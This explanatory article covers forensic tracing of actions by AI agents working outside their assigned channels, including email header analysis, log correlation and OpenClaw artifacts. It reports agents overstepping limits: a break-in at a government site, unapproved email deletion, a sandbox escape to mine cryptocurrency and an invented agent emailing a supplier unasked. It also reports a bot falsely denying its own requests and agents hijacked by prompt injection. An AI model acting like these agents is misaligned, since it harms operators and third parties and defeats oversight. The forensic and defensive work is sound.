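# Tracing and answering for AI agents that act outside their operators' channels

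## Agents, senders and the chain from an action to a responsible person

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a mailbox. Agents work through the same servers and accounts that people use, so an organisation can find an action in its records that is not linked to any person. For example, a recipient might complain about an email from the organisation's mail server, and the administrators might find that no laptop or phone was online and no user had an open session when it was sent.

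Even if no device can be linked to an email, some program handed the message to the mail server. That program can run on the server itself, on a rented machine in another country, or inside a cloud service that holds a key to the mailbox. There may be no record identifying the program, or nobody may have thought to look where the record is kept.

NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), a release from a company that sells access controls for agents, describes a close real parallel. Two Grok Bots, assistants that xAI supplies to businesses, made 31 requests over five days to employees' calendars, mailboxes and other work tools. Nobody had asked for the requests, and some came while the owner's laptop was shut and asleep. The bots' chat history didn't show them. The only log that did was in NewCore's gateway, a checkpoint through which the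 company routes its agents' requests, and the gateway blocked all 31. The requests started on remote servers, so closing the laptop made no difference, as SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié* explains. They were caused by a background check-in feature that xAI had built into the product. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that the feature remains on by default. The figures are NewCore's own and advertise its gateway, though NewCore also says that xAI's support team confirmed the feature and that xAI later added a way to turn it off.

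This arrangement is becoming common. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google now offer personal agents that keep working when the user is not. Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026) points out that these agents largely run in the provider's cloud and reach a person's information through accounts, regardless of which phone or laptop the person uses. Looking for a device is therefore the wrong way to start tracing them.

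### Terms

A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task. A single model may have thousands of runs going at once, so knowing which model was involved does little to identify the run. The *operator* is the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it its task and access. The *model provider* is the company whose servers run the model that the agent calls. The operator and the model provider are often different parties. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an OpenClaw PR agent* describes a pitch that a journalist received from an agent. The agent's operator was a 19-year-old student in Manchester, its software was OpenClaw (an agent program that people can run on their own machines), and its model came from Anthropic.

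The *infrastructure owner* is whoever controls the server, network or platform where the action took place, and is sometimes also the operator. An *assigned channel* is a route for acting or communicating that the operator deliberately gave the agent, such as a mailbox with its own address. An agent that finds or builds another route is acting outside its assigned channels, even if it does no harm.

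A *transcript* is the stored record of a run's instructions, model output, tool calls and tool results. It is separate from the account the agent gives if someone later asks what happened. When NewCore's researchers asked, the bot wrongly replied that it had made no calls. SocialMag reports NewCore's explanation that the background cycles were probably missing from the history the model could consult. A system with no record of an event can give a false answer about it without any intent to deceive. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig, interviewed in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, concludes that oversight has to rest on sources the agent cannot modify.

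### The chain

Tracing follows a chain from an action to a process, an agent run, an account, a person or organisation, and finally legal responsibility. *Attribution* means establishing the links from the action to the person or organisation. Each link needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence that can establish it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action to process | Server and system logs that tie the action to a program and a time | Which task the program was working on |
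| Process to run | A transcript with a tool call that matches the action in time and content | Who started the run, or which other agent did |
| Run to account | The model provider's log of calls; the credentials that the run used | Who controlled the account that day |
| Account to person or organisation | Payment and sign-in records, contracts, answers to a subpoena | Whether they ordered, permitted or even knew of the act |
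| Person or organisation to legal responsibility | The applicable law, contracts, evidence of intent or of care | How several parties divide the burden |

The right-hand column shows why success at one link does not settle the next. This problem predates AI agents. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lin imagines an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas whose owner, Karen, knows nothing about it. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, controls her machine from Greece. The head of that group is friends with a Russian intelligence officer, who recently complained to him over dinner about the San Francisco facility. Lin distinguishes three kinds of answer to "Who is responsible?": a machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately to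 blame. Finding one may give clues to the next but doesn't identify it. For example, forensics can lead to the machine in Greece, but someone else may have used George's stolen login.

Agents make Lin's middle answer, the person who pressed the keys, harder to give because there may be no such person. An investigator first has to identify the process, the run inside that process and the account that pays for the run before asking about people.

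"Account" is also ambiguous. An agent that sends email typically uses at least two accounts: the mailbox it writes from and the account at the model provider through which it calls the model. They can belong to different people, and different companies hold the records. As Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?*, the party that suffers the action sees the traffic and the source accounts but not the model calls behind them, while the model provider sees the calls and the account they belong to but not what the agent did with the answers. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the victim and OpenAI each held half of the evidence until their investigations met. Chocron and colleagues think existing methods are good enough for any single incident, but they worry that every case needs its own slow investigation across several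 organisations. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, no outside provider has a log to search.

The chain can also branch within a single organisation, since one agent may plan a step and another carry it out. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing systems of several agents, lists what a record must contain for anyone to reconstruct the chain afterwards: who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, with which tool, under whose authority and against which constraints. A log entry that says only "the agent decided" omits the details an investigator needs.

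*Accountability*, a separate matter, means settling who must explain the action, repair the harm or bear a penalty. An AI system is not a legal person, so this must be a human being or an organisation. A successful trace may still end at the wrong one, such as a person who lent their name to an account but has no say in what it does. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a Chinese national identity layer for agents. Its goal is a reliable path, under due process, from an agent's action to a "definite legal principal". The paper concedes that a definite principal is not necessarily the responsible one.

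A party can also be held accountable before attribution is complete. Lin gives the example of a warship that fires a missile at another country's ship in peacetime. The warship's state has to answer for the missile at once, and has to support any claim that the captain went rogue. Lin finds no settled convention of this kind for cyber incidents, where deciding who is responsible remains partly a political judgement.

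### How links go missing

Four general causes account for much of the trouble.

- Shared credentials: when an agent works through an employee's own login, the log may show only the employee, a practice that the US standards agency NIST warned about in August 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi firm explores security concerns* (2026).
- Relaying through another service: the receiving side sees the relay's address, and the default outgoing addresses of Grok Bot, according to the documentation from xAI, identify the product and not the customer.
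- Scheduled or delegated work: a timed job has no user message just before it, and when one agent passes a task to another the log may hold only the second agent's call, as in an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026).
- Deleted records: an internet provider may keep its list of which customer had which address for only a short time, Lin notes, and after that the address leads nowhere.

### What "emergent" means here

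People often call an agent's unexpected act *emergent*, meaning that the model arrived at the act, and the steps that led to it, while pursuing something else. The operator did not ask for it and no developer wrote it into the program. The term does not imply that the act had no cause or that the agent had wishes of its own.

Live Science reports that an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics service, a government site, on June 18, 2026. The agent had been assigned to research public healthcare spending and met blocks while looking for information. No available account suggests that anybody told it to break in. Degioanni says that much apparent autonomy consists of agents filling gaps in their instructions, and that it is hard to tell from the outside whether an agent is interpreting its instructions or acting autonomously.

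xAI had designed Grok Bot's habit of checking in, so at least that part of its requests was not emergent in this sense. The requests still looked just as spontaneous to the employees, one of whom had turned down the bot's offers of recurring work four times in an afternoon. Before calling an action emergent, an investigator therefore has to look at the product's built-in behaviour as well as the operator's instructions. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, proposes a scale for this. The investigator works backwards through the transcript from each significant action and classes it as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The records often won't support anything firmer than the last class.

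William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011) is an early fictional treatment of the mail-server version of the problem. It concerns ELOPe, a program that a large internet company builds to make its users' emails more persuasive (synopsis in Hertling, *the lost kickstarter campaign*, 2014). According to John Walker's review at Fourmilab (2014), ELOPe can read and modify all the mail passing through the company's system, and uses this access to promote its own success. A message altered by such a program would presumably still carry its human author's name, which is the same problem that shared credentials create. ELOPe has a drive to survive in the novel, but a research task and an obstacle were enough to make the Medicare agent act as it did.

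### Five explanations that look alike

If the administrators in the opening example have the message and a valid credential but no device, at least five explanations fit. Only one of them involves an agent going beyond its task on its own.

The sender of an email may be an ordinary script. Programs sent email unattended long before language models existed, and *Automate the Boring Stuff*, a programming book for beginners, has a chapter on how to do it. The book recommends giving scripts a separate email account so that bugs do not affect the personal one, which can also save investigators time. A script's actions are written in its code rather than chosen by a model, so anyone who finds the code can read what it does.

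Somebody may also have taken over the account. According to Forensic Focus' *Cyber Unpacked S3:E2 // IR Beyond Malware* (2026), investigators check Microsoft 365 mailboxes for traces such as forwarding rules that the owner never set and abuse of OAuth, which lets a user give an outside application access to an account without sharing the password. Legitimate agents often get their access through OAuth too, so an unfamiliar application with access to the account is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that a thief or an agent was involved.

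An agent that exceeds its task still uses access its operator granted. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. It binned or archived hundreds of them, and she could stop it only by killing the processes on the computer where it ran, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Yue explained that her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its working history and lost her instruction. Because the agent was using her mailbox, a log organized by account would probably have listed its actions under her name. The transcript distinguishes this case from a takeover because it shows that Yue gave a real instruction and the agent later departed from it.

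A hijacked agent also has a transcript, but the instruction that hijacked it came from an attacker. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker plants text where the agent will read it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that success rates had been falling, but that attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, according to developers' figures for models released up to July 2025. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a case in which one planted instruction began an attack that installed OpenClaw on thousands of systems without consent. The owner of such a machine is a victim and not the agent's operator, so tracing an action only as far as the machine does not identify the person responsible.

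India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, made a similar distinction in an advisory of October 15, 2026. According to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, it separated agents that had exceeded their research or evaluation tasks from agents that criminals had deliberately aimed at a target. The organisations in the research cases could hardly have made that distinction themselves, because none of them had noticed the access until the AI companies reported it.

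Finally, the agent may be doing roughly what its operator set it to do, while the operator hides or has forgotten about it. Semafor's emailing agent identified itself as an AI, and its operator talked to the journalist. By contrast, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) describes an email to the security writer Bruce Schneier whose sender claimed to be an autonomous agent with its own mail server and orders not to use its operator's identity. An operator can also simply forget an agent. For example, an employee might schedule an agent to send a weekly message and then leave the company while the agent keeps running. Recipients can't distinguish this agent from one whose operator is hiding until somebody finds the job in the server's schedule.

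## How a mail server sends a message that no device submitted

The mail standards do not require a message to start with a person, a laptop or a phone. *Message Submission for Mail* (Gellens and Klensin, 2011) defines the program that composes and submits mail as a process that acts "often on behalf of a user". A timer or a web form can also start that process. (The standards call the program a "message user agent", an older term unrelated to AI.) *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008) sets the rules for passing mail between computers, known as SMTP, but leaves how a message reaches the first computer as "a local matter". What an investigator can learn about the submission therefore depends on the software the organisation runs and the logs it keeps.

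### From composition to delivery

A mail program composes an ordinary email from a body and a header with fields such as From, To and Subject. The program then submits the message to a submission server, normally through port 587 (a port is a numbered entrance for network traffic). The server, which requires a login by default, puts the message in a queue of outgoing mail. It then relays the message to the recipient's mail server, sometimes through other servers, and the last server delivers it to the mailbox.

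One server transfers a message to another with three commands. MAIL gives an address for the sender, RCPT gives the address of a recipient, and DATA carries the message, including its header. Once the receiving server confirms that it has the data, it is responsible for delivering the message or reporting a failure.

The addresses in MAIL and RCPT form the *envelope*. They can differ from the addresses in the message header, and mail programs usually display only those in the header. Klensin warns that there is "no inherent relationship" between the two sets. Differences are often innocent. For example, a mailing list puts its manager's address on the envelope so that error reports go there, and blind-copied recipients appear in RCPT commands but not in the header.

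A program that writes its own From line may leave the envelope sender at its default, which names the account the program runs under. The delivering server copies the envelope sender into a Return-Path line at the top of the message, where the recipient can see it. Blind-copy recipients normally appear only in server logs, so an investigator who works only from the complaint can miss other people who got the email.

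Even when no agent is involved, a queued message can leave the server while the sender's device is offline. If the recipient's server doesn't respond, the sending server keeps the message and tries again. Klensin recommends waiting at least 30 minutes between attempts and generally continuing for at least four or five days. An employee might press "send" on Friday evening and shut the laptop, and the message might leave on Sunday. Administrators therefore need to check which devices were online when the message entered the queue. Servers also generate some mail themselves, such as notices of failed delivery, which have an empty envelope sender.

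### What the header records

Every server that handles a message adds a *Received* line with its own name, the computer it got the message from and the time. Klensin requires servers to put each new line at the top, and forbids them to reorder or delete the older ones. A reader can therefore trace the message from its origin to the mailbox by starting at the bottom line and reading upwards.

An investigator reads the Received lines from the top down, starting by trusting the top line because the recipient's own server wrote it. Lines further down may be false, since a sender can type invented ones into a message before submitting it, and the servers that follow will add real ones above them. The investigator therefore continues down only as long as each line fits the one above it and some server's log can confirm it. The "from" part of a line should hold both the name that the sending computer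 gave for itself, which can be false, and the network address that the receiving server saw on the connection, which is more reliable.

A short code in each Received line indicates whether the sender logged in. *ESMTP and LMTP Transmission Types Registration* (Newman, 2004) builds these codes on ESMTP, which is SMTP with extensions. It registered ESMTPA for a connection with a login, ESMTPS for an encrypted one and ESMTPSA for one with both. If the bottom Received line has plain ESMTP and an internal address, the message probably came through a relay that didn't require a login. Newman cautions that an attacker can alter these codes and that comparing the header with the servers' logs is more reliable. He also complains that administrators who strip Received lines to hide their internal servers make abuse harder to diagnose.

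Even genuine Received lines are easy to misread. *draft-ietf-emailcore-as-28 ietf last call Secdir review* (Dürst, 2026) is a message to a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the mail standards. One of its Received lines gives the source as "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, which could suggest that a program on the IETF's server wrote the message. However, the header also has the mark of a virus filter at the IETF, so the filter probably checked the message and handed it back to the mail software on the same machine. To trace the message further back, an investigator would have to find the queue entry from before the filter took it.

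The *Message-ID* is one of two identifiers that connect a message to the logs. This header field stays the same as the message travels, so it can help find one email in the logs of several organisations. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008) requires the computer that generates the ID to make it unique, and suggests combining the date and time, something like a process number, and the computer's domain name. The sending program can choose another format, so the ID is a clue to the software but doesn't prove anything by itself. If the program doesn't supply an ID, the submission server should add one.

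A reply also carries the Message-ID of the email it answers, in a field called In-Reply-To. If an unexplained message has this field, whatever composed it probably had access to the earlier email, which narrows down the mailboxes to examine.

A *queue ID* is the label a mail server gives a message in its queue, and the next server assigns a new one. Postfix, a widely used mail server program, includes the queue ID in its log lines about a message, so a single search for the ID finds the full record of the message's passage through that server. Postfix can reuse its default short IDs after a while, so the search has to include the date.

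### Five ways into the queue without a user's device

When a person submits mail from a laptop in the ordinary way, the Postfix log has a line like this invented one:

```
postfix/smtpd[7731]: 3B90E2A011: client=laptop14.example.org[10.0.2.14],
    sasl_method=PLAIN, sasl_username=maria
```

The line contains the queue ID, the name and address of the submitting machine, and the login name. The routes below leave less information or leave it somewhere else.

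By default, any program on a Postfix mail server can submit a message by running the `sendmail` command, whichever user account it runs under. The command puts the message in a directory named maildrop, and a component called pickup collects it from there, as Postfix's *PICKUP(8)* describes. No network connection is involved, so there is no source address or login to record. The log contains the envelope sender and the numeric user ID of the account the program ran under, but not the program's name or process ID.

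Web applications such as contact forms and online shops often use the same `sendmail` command, and the log then shows the web server's user ID. If several websites run under that account, the ID doesn't identify which one sent the message. Sites written in PHP can add a header field that names the script. Palo Alto Networks' *Email sent using an automated system or script detected* describes a security alert for such fields. The alert has only "informational" severity because the mail is often legitimate, although hacked websites send it too. A variation picks out known senders who don't usually send mail by script. The header doesn't identify the visitor or program whose request ran the script, so an investigator has to look in the web server's access log for a request at the same second.

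On Linux, a program called cron runs jobs at set times. If a job sends mail from the mail server, the mail log again shows only a user ID, but cron's log can add the command and its start time. Cron also emails the job's owner any text the job prints, unless someone has turned this off, so a job can cause an email without containing an instruction to send one. Neither log records who set up the job or why. Some agent programs also keep their own schedule, which doesn't appear in cron's list.

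In Microsoft 365, an administrator can give an application permission to send mail from the organisation's mailboxes with no user signed in. The application creates the message inside Microsoft's service, so a Postfix server on the organisation's premises may have no trace of it. Microsoft's message trace shows the sender, recipient, time and Message-ID. The mailbox's audit log can add the application's ID and a network address if the organisation's licence and settings cover sending. Neither record shows why the application sent the message. The ID identifies the application but not an agent run within it, and the address may belong to the application vendor's data centre, which many customers share.

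A user can also link a personal mailbox to an AI assistant and let the assistant send mail from it. To the recipient, this mail looks just like the user's own. It has the user's address on both the envelope and the From line, and it comes from the usual mail provider with the usual signature.

Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* reports an unverified claim of this kind from September 2026. In a screenshot, ChatGPT appears to admit that it searched a user's linked Gmail account for FBI contacts, wrote to them without permission and got a "SENT" confirmation from Gmail. The newspaper could not confirm the claim, and the original Reddit post is gone. Even a genuine screenshot would contain only a chatbot's account of its own actions, and Grok Bot's false denial shows how unreliable such accounts can be. The confirmation would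 show at most that Gmail had accepted the message for sending. To test the claim, an investigator would need the message itself, Google's record of the application that used the mailbox, and the stored tool call.

**An internal relay without a login.** Many organisations run a mail relay for printers, monitoring systems and other equipment that can't easily log in. Gellens and Klensin permit this where the server has already established authorisation in another way, for instance because the sender is inside a protected part of the network. They also warn that address checks are easy to fool unless the whole path between sender and server is trustworthy. The log line resembles the one for the laptop, but it stops after the address:

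```
postfix/smtpd[7740]: 5D02C2A01F: client=build7.example.org[10.0.4.17]
```

Many programs and people may use the machine at that address, so the search has to continue in that machine's own records.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

Receiving servers run three common checks on a sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. Passing them does not prove who wrote the email, though people often assume it does.

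With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for it. The receiving server takes the domain from the envelope sender and checks whether the connecting server's address is on the list. A pass shows that the domain's owner authorised that server.

In DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending side signs the body and selected header fields with a private key, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key that the signing domain publishes. A valid signature shows that someone with the domain's private key signed the message and that the signed parts have not changed since.

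Neither SPF nor DKIM checks whether the domain it verifies matches the one in the visible From line. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) adds this check. A message passes DMARC if it has passed SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the From line. DMARC also lets a domain's owner state how receivers should treat failures and ask them for reports on the use of the domain. The current version of the standard replaced the previous one in May 2026.

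An AI agent's email can pass all three checks. A company's mail server typically signs whatever it accepts for sending, whether an employee, a billing script or an agent submitted it. Klensin noted in 2008 that methods of this sort generally authenticate one server to another, not users or their machines. For example, the visible signature on Dürst's message belongs to the IETF's domain, although the author writes from a Japanese university. The signature shows that the IETF's system handled the message, but it is not evidence of who typed it.

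The checks are more useful for deciding whether the organisation's systems sent the message at all. Klensin says even "fairly casual users" can make an email appear to come from somewhere else. If a message fails all three checks and its identifiers are nowhere in the organisation's logs, somebody elsewhere probably forged the address. A failure alone is weaker evidence, because forwarding can make a genuine message fail SPF, and changes in transit can invalidate its DKIM signature. DMARC reports can also help by listing the addresses of servers that send mail under the domain's name, which may include those of a cloud service the administrators didn't know about.

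### A worked example

In this invented case, a supplier rings a company about an email from its facilities department asking for the price of two replacement disks. Nobody in the department wrote it. It left at 03:12 at night, when no employee had a session open. The supplier forwards the full header, of which these lines matter:

```
Return-Path: <opsbot@example.org>
Received: from mail.example.org (mail.example.org [192.0.2.25])
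    by mx.supplier.example with ESMTPS id 7Q2M;
    Tue, 6 Oct 2026 03:12:43 +0000
Received: by mail.example.org (Postfix, from userid 1007)
    id 4C81F2A03B; Tue, 6 Oct 2026 03:12:41 +0000
From: Facilities <facilities@example.org>
Message-Id: <20261006031241.4C81F2A03B@mail.example.org>
```

The bottom Received line has a user ID instead of a sending computer, which is how Postfix marks mail from a program on the mail server itself. The envelope sender, preserved in the Return-Path, is `opsbot` and doesn't match the From line. The message passed DMARC, as expected, because it came from the company's mail server.

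A forger could have written the bottom line, so the administrators search their own mail log for the queue ID, `4C81F2A03B`. They find these entries, shortened here:

```
03:12:41 postfix/pickup[2210]: 4C81F2A03B: uid=1007 from=<opsbot>
03:12:41 postfix/qmgr[1187]: 4C81F2A03B: from=<opsbot@example.org>,
    size=1312, nrcpt=1 (queue active)
03:12:43 postfix/smtp[8849]: 4C81F2A03B: to=<sales@supplier.example>,
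    status=sent (250 OK 7Q2M)
```

The last entry includes the supplier's ID for the message, `7Q2M`, which also appears in the supplier's Received line, so the two organisations are looking at the same email. The value `nrcpt=1` means the message had one recipient, so nobody got a blind copy.

User ID 1007 belongs to an account named opsbot. The company created it for an AI agent that checks the servers overnight and reports problems through a ticket system, its assigned channel. A backup script runs under the same account, so the mail log doesn't show which of them sent the message. The number 2210 in the first entry doesn't identify the sender either, because it is the process ID of pickup, which collected the message after another program had queued it.

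The administrators turn to a different log, in which the server records every program that starts:

```
02:55:02 pid=6120 ppid=1    uid=1007 auid=unset /opt/opsbot/runner --run r-5f19
03:12:40 pid=8839 ppid=6120 uid=1007 auid=unset /bin/bash
03:12:41 pid=8841 ppid=8839 uid=1007 auid=unset /usr/sbin/sendmail -t
```

Each process has a number (`pid`) and the number of the parent process that started it (`ppid`). From the bottom up, a shell started `sendmail`, and the agent's runner program started the shell. The `auid` field normally holds the ID of the user whose login session a process descends from. Here it is unset, which is consistent with nobody being logged in.

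This log contains no queue ID, so the administrators have matched it to the mail log by user ID and time alone. If the backup script had also called `sendmail` in that second, the match would be ambiguous. They check it against the transcript of run `r-5f19`:

```
call 36  03:12:31  write_file  note.txt   (1 file written)
call 37  03:12:40  shell       sendmail -t < note.txt   (exit 0)
```

The supplier received the same text that the agent wrote to `note.txt` in call 36, including the false From line. This match in content is much stronger evidence than the match in time. In earlier calls, the agent had found two failing disks and come across the supplier's address in an old order. Its instructions were to open tickets and did not mention writing to suppliers.

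Without the log of program starts, which many Linux servers do not keep unless an administrator sets it up, the administrators could have used the mail log to trace the message to the opsbot account, but not to tell whether the agent or the backup script sent it. The shell and `sendmail` finished within seconds, so a list of running programs the next morning would not have included them. The administrators could have searched all their transcripts for the text about the disks, but this would have worked only if the transcript still existed and they knew where to find it. If an employee had installed a private agent under the same account, the administrators might never have looked in the right place, and they could have traced the message no further than the user ID.

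### Telling the five explanations apart

Mail records alone rarely show whether a message came from an agent that exceeded its task, a script, a thief or an operator who has forgotten about a job. The distinguishing evidence is usually in the process log, the sign-in records or the transcript.

| Explanation | Observation that tells it apart | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary script sent the message | The code contains the wording or a template for it, and the process made no call to a model | Process log, then the script file |
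| Somebody took over the account | A login or a new application permission that the owner does not recognise, at or before the time of sending | Sign-in records, application permissions, mail server log |
| An agent exceeded its task | A tool call matches the message, but neither the operator's instructions nor anything the agent read asked for it | Transcript |
| An attacker hijacked an agent | A tool call matches the message, and the agent had earlier read outside text telling it to send something | Transcript, including the web pages and emails the agent read |
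| An agent did roughly what its operator had set it to do, and the operator is hiding or has forgotten | A tool call matches the message, and the instructions or a scheduled job asked for it | Transcript, job schedule, record of who created the job |

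## Finding the responsible agent inside one's own systems

In the disk email example, the administrators only had to choose between one agent and one backup script. A large organisation's agents may have thousands of runs active at once under a single account, so finding the account hardly narrows the search. Investigators with full access can still compare each run's records with the place, time and content of the suspicious action.

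### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes how the team had to do this while training ROME, an AI model built for agent work. ROME was in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks in isolated test environments, receives a score for each attempt and changes accordingly. Each attempt is a run in the sense used here.

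Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured rule for outgoing traffic or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals.

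The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its system measurements and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular runs in which the agent called tools and executed code. In the model logs for those runs, the team found the tool calls and code that had led to the traffic. The agent had gone outside its test environment, opened an unauthorised connection to an external address and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The task prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it.

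The team used the timestamps to narrow its search, which matters when the software managing the test environments can run tens of thousands of them at once. The tool calls are stronger evidence because they connect a run to the traffic by content as well as by time. Outsiders can't work out how likely a coincidence was, because the team's account leaves out the number of alerts and how closely the times matched. It also doesn't mention a check of what the agent had read during those runs, which would help rule out a hijacking by planted text.

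### How much a match in time proves

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 agents, each of which makes network calls in 5% of one-minute windows, and the firewall raises an alert at 03:12. On average, 50 agents (1,000 × 0.05) will have made a network call in that minute by chance, so the fact that a particular agent made one is very weak evidence that it triggered the alert.

Several alerts are far more informative if one agent caused them all. An uninvolved agent has a 5% chance of matching each alert, and if the alerts are independent, the investigator can multiply these chances to get the agent's chance of matching them all.

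| Number of alerts | Chance that one uninvolved agent matches them all | Average number of chance matches among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 million (about 1.6 in 100 million) | 0.000016 |

With six alerts, the chance that any uninvolved agent matches them all is about 1.6 in 100,000. An agent that does match is therefore a very good suspect if the alerts are independent, but often they aren't.

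Agents tend to be busy at the same times. The system that trained ROME launches many new runs right after each model update, and activity then falls until only a few slow runs remain. If all six alerts fall in these peaks, and 60% of agents are making network calls during a peak, each uninvolved agent has a 4.7% chance (0.6⁶) of matching all six. About 47 of the 1,000 agents would match by chance.

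Some agents are also much busier than others. An agent that makes calls in half of all windows has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six alerts, so an organisation with 20 such agents should expect about 0.3 chance matches from them alone. A security agent that looks into every firewall alert would match all six without having caused them. And if one connection sets off six alerts in the same minute, the investigator effectively has only one alert.

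Inaccurate clocks weaken the evidence too. If the firewall's clock and the agents' clocks may differ by a couple of minutes, the investigator must accept matches within a window of about five minutes. An agent's chance of being active in the window then rises from 5% to about 23%, and the average number of agents that match all six alerts by chance rises from 0.000016 to 0.13.

Investigators can check for these problems by shifting all the alert times by the same amount and counting how many agents match the shifted times. In a system with regular peaks, the shift should be a whole number of cycles, so that the shifted times also fall in busy periods. If dozens of agents match them, a match with the real times is only weak evidence that an agent is responsible.

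Six alerts also don't help much if each run is short. A ten-minute run can't match all six if they are spread over a week, so the investigator has to explain each alert separately and may start with about 50 candidate runs each time. The investigator can then use the content of the tool calls to identify the right run. If every test environment has its own network address and the firewall records it, the investigator can go straight from the alert to the environment.

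### What an agent leaves on disk

Matching by content requires records of what the agent did. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* identifies the records OpenClaw leaves behind. Two researchers in Germany installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual Linux machine and carried out a series of actions, including setting up the agent and giving it tasks. They copied the whole disk after each action and compared consecutive copies to see which files the action had created, changed, renamed or deleted. They also read the source code to learn where the program stores data. They didn't examine the computer's working memory or network traffic, or test how long the traces last.

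Most of the evidence is in a hidden folder called `.openclaw` in the user's home directory.

| Location | What it can show | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| `agents/<id>/sessions/*.jsonl` | Transcripts, with messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning that the model provider returned | They don't contain the exact full text that the model received at each step |
| `agents/<id>/sessions/sessions.json` | Which transcript belongs to which conversation, and which agent started a subagent | Some entries reflect only the latest state |
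| `openclaw.json` and its backups | The model, communication channels and permissions, with earlier settings | The backups only approximate the settings at a given moment |
| `workspace/` | Standing instructions, and notes the agent has kept about its user and work | The user or the agent may have changed them since |
| `cron/` | Scheduled jobs and the history of their runs | The request that led to a job is elsewhere, if it survives |
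| `subagents/runs.json` | The task, start and end of each subagent | OpenClaw may remove entries an hour after creating them, or sooner |
| `/tmp/openclaw/*.log` | The start and end of each tool call, with the ID of the run | OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours |

OpenClaw deletes old log files when it starts, so an administrator who restarts a misbehaving agent may destroy evidence. Deleted conversations are easier to recover, because OpenClaw removes them from its index but leaves the transcript on disk with `.deleted` and a timestamp added to the filename.

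The researchers divide an investigation into phases. In the first, the investigator establishes which model each suspected agent used and which tools and permissions it had at the time of the action. The investigator can then rule out any agent that had no tool capable of performing the action.

The investigator next reconstructs what the agent knew. The agent's notes may have changed since the incident, but the transcript contains the text of files the agent read or wrote, so the investigator can recover some earlier versions. Changes that a person made directly to those files don't appear there. The transcript also marks the points where OpenClaw replaced a long history with a summary. The agent may have lost instructions given before such a point, which is how Summer Yue explained the loss of her order not to delete emails.

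The investigator then checks who communicated with the agent and what they could see. Telegram messages, for example, include the sender's name, user ID and the time. Depending on the model, OpenClaw may hide the agent's tool calls and reasoning from the user, even though the transcript includes them. A user can therefore truthfully deny knowing about an action that is fully recorded in the agent's files.

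Next, the investigator builds a timeline of actions. Each tool call shares an ID with its result and its entries in the run log. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may mean that somebody altered the transcript. Finally, the investigator uses all of this to decide where the action came from.

### Deciding where an action came from

For the last phase, the researchers propose the four-point scale of origin, which runs from direct instruction to indeterminate. The email about the failing disks could fall into any class, depending on what the run's records contained.

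| Origin | What the investigator would find in the disk example |
|---|---|
| Directly instructed | "If a disk fails, email the supplier for a price" |
| Interpreted from an ambiguous instruction | "Make sure that failing disks get replaced" |
| Begun by the agent | Instructions to open tickets, and no request from anyone to contact a supplier |
| Indeterminate | No transcript, or one too incomplete to show the instructions |

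The actual instructions were to open tickets, so the agent began this action itself. Other cases will be harder, because people can disagree about how much an instruction like "deal with the disks" allows. The study doesn't test whether two investigators would put an action in the same class. The scale also has no separate class for instructions an attacker planted, or for behaviour the product's developer built in, like Grok Bot's check-ins. An investigator should record these separately, since different people may have to answer for them.

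The model's stored reasoning can help show why it chose an action, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers found that the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries of the reasoning rather than the full text. They also cite research showing that models' reasoning often omits information that influenced their answers.

Scheduled jobs can make an action the user requested look like one the agent started on its own. If an agent sends a report at 06:00 on Monday, the user may have asked for a weekly report a month earlier, in a different conversation. OpenClaw can also run a scheduled job in a separate session, so the action may not be in the main transcript. The investigator needs to find the job in the `cron` folder and then look for the request that created it.

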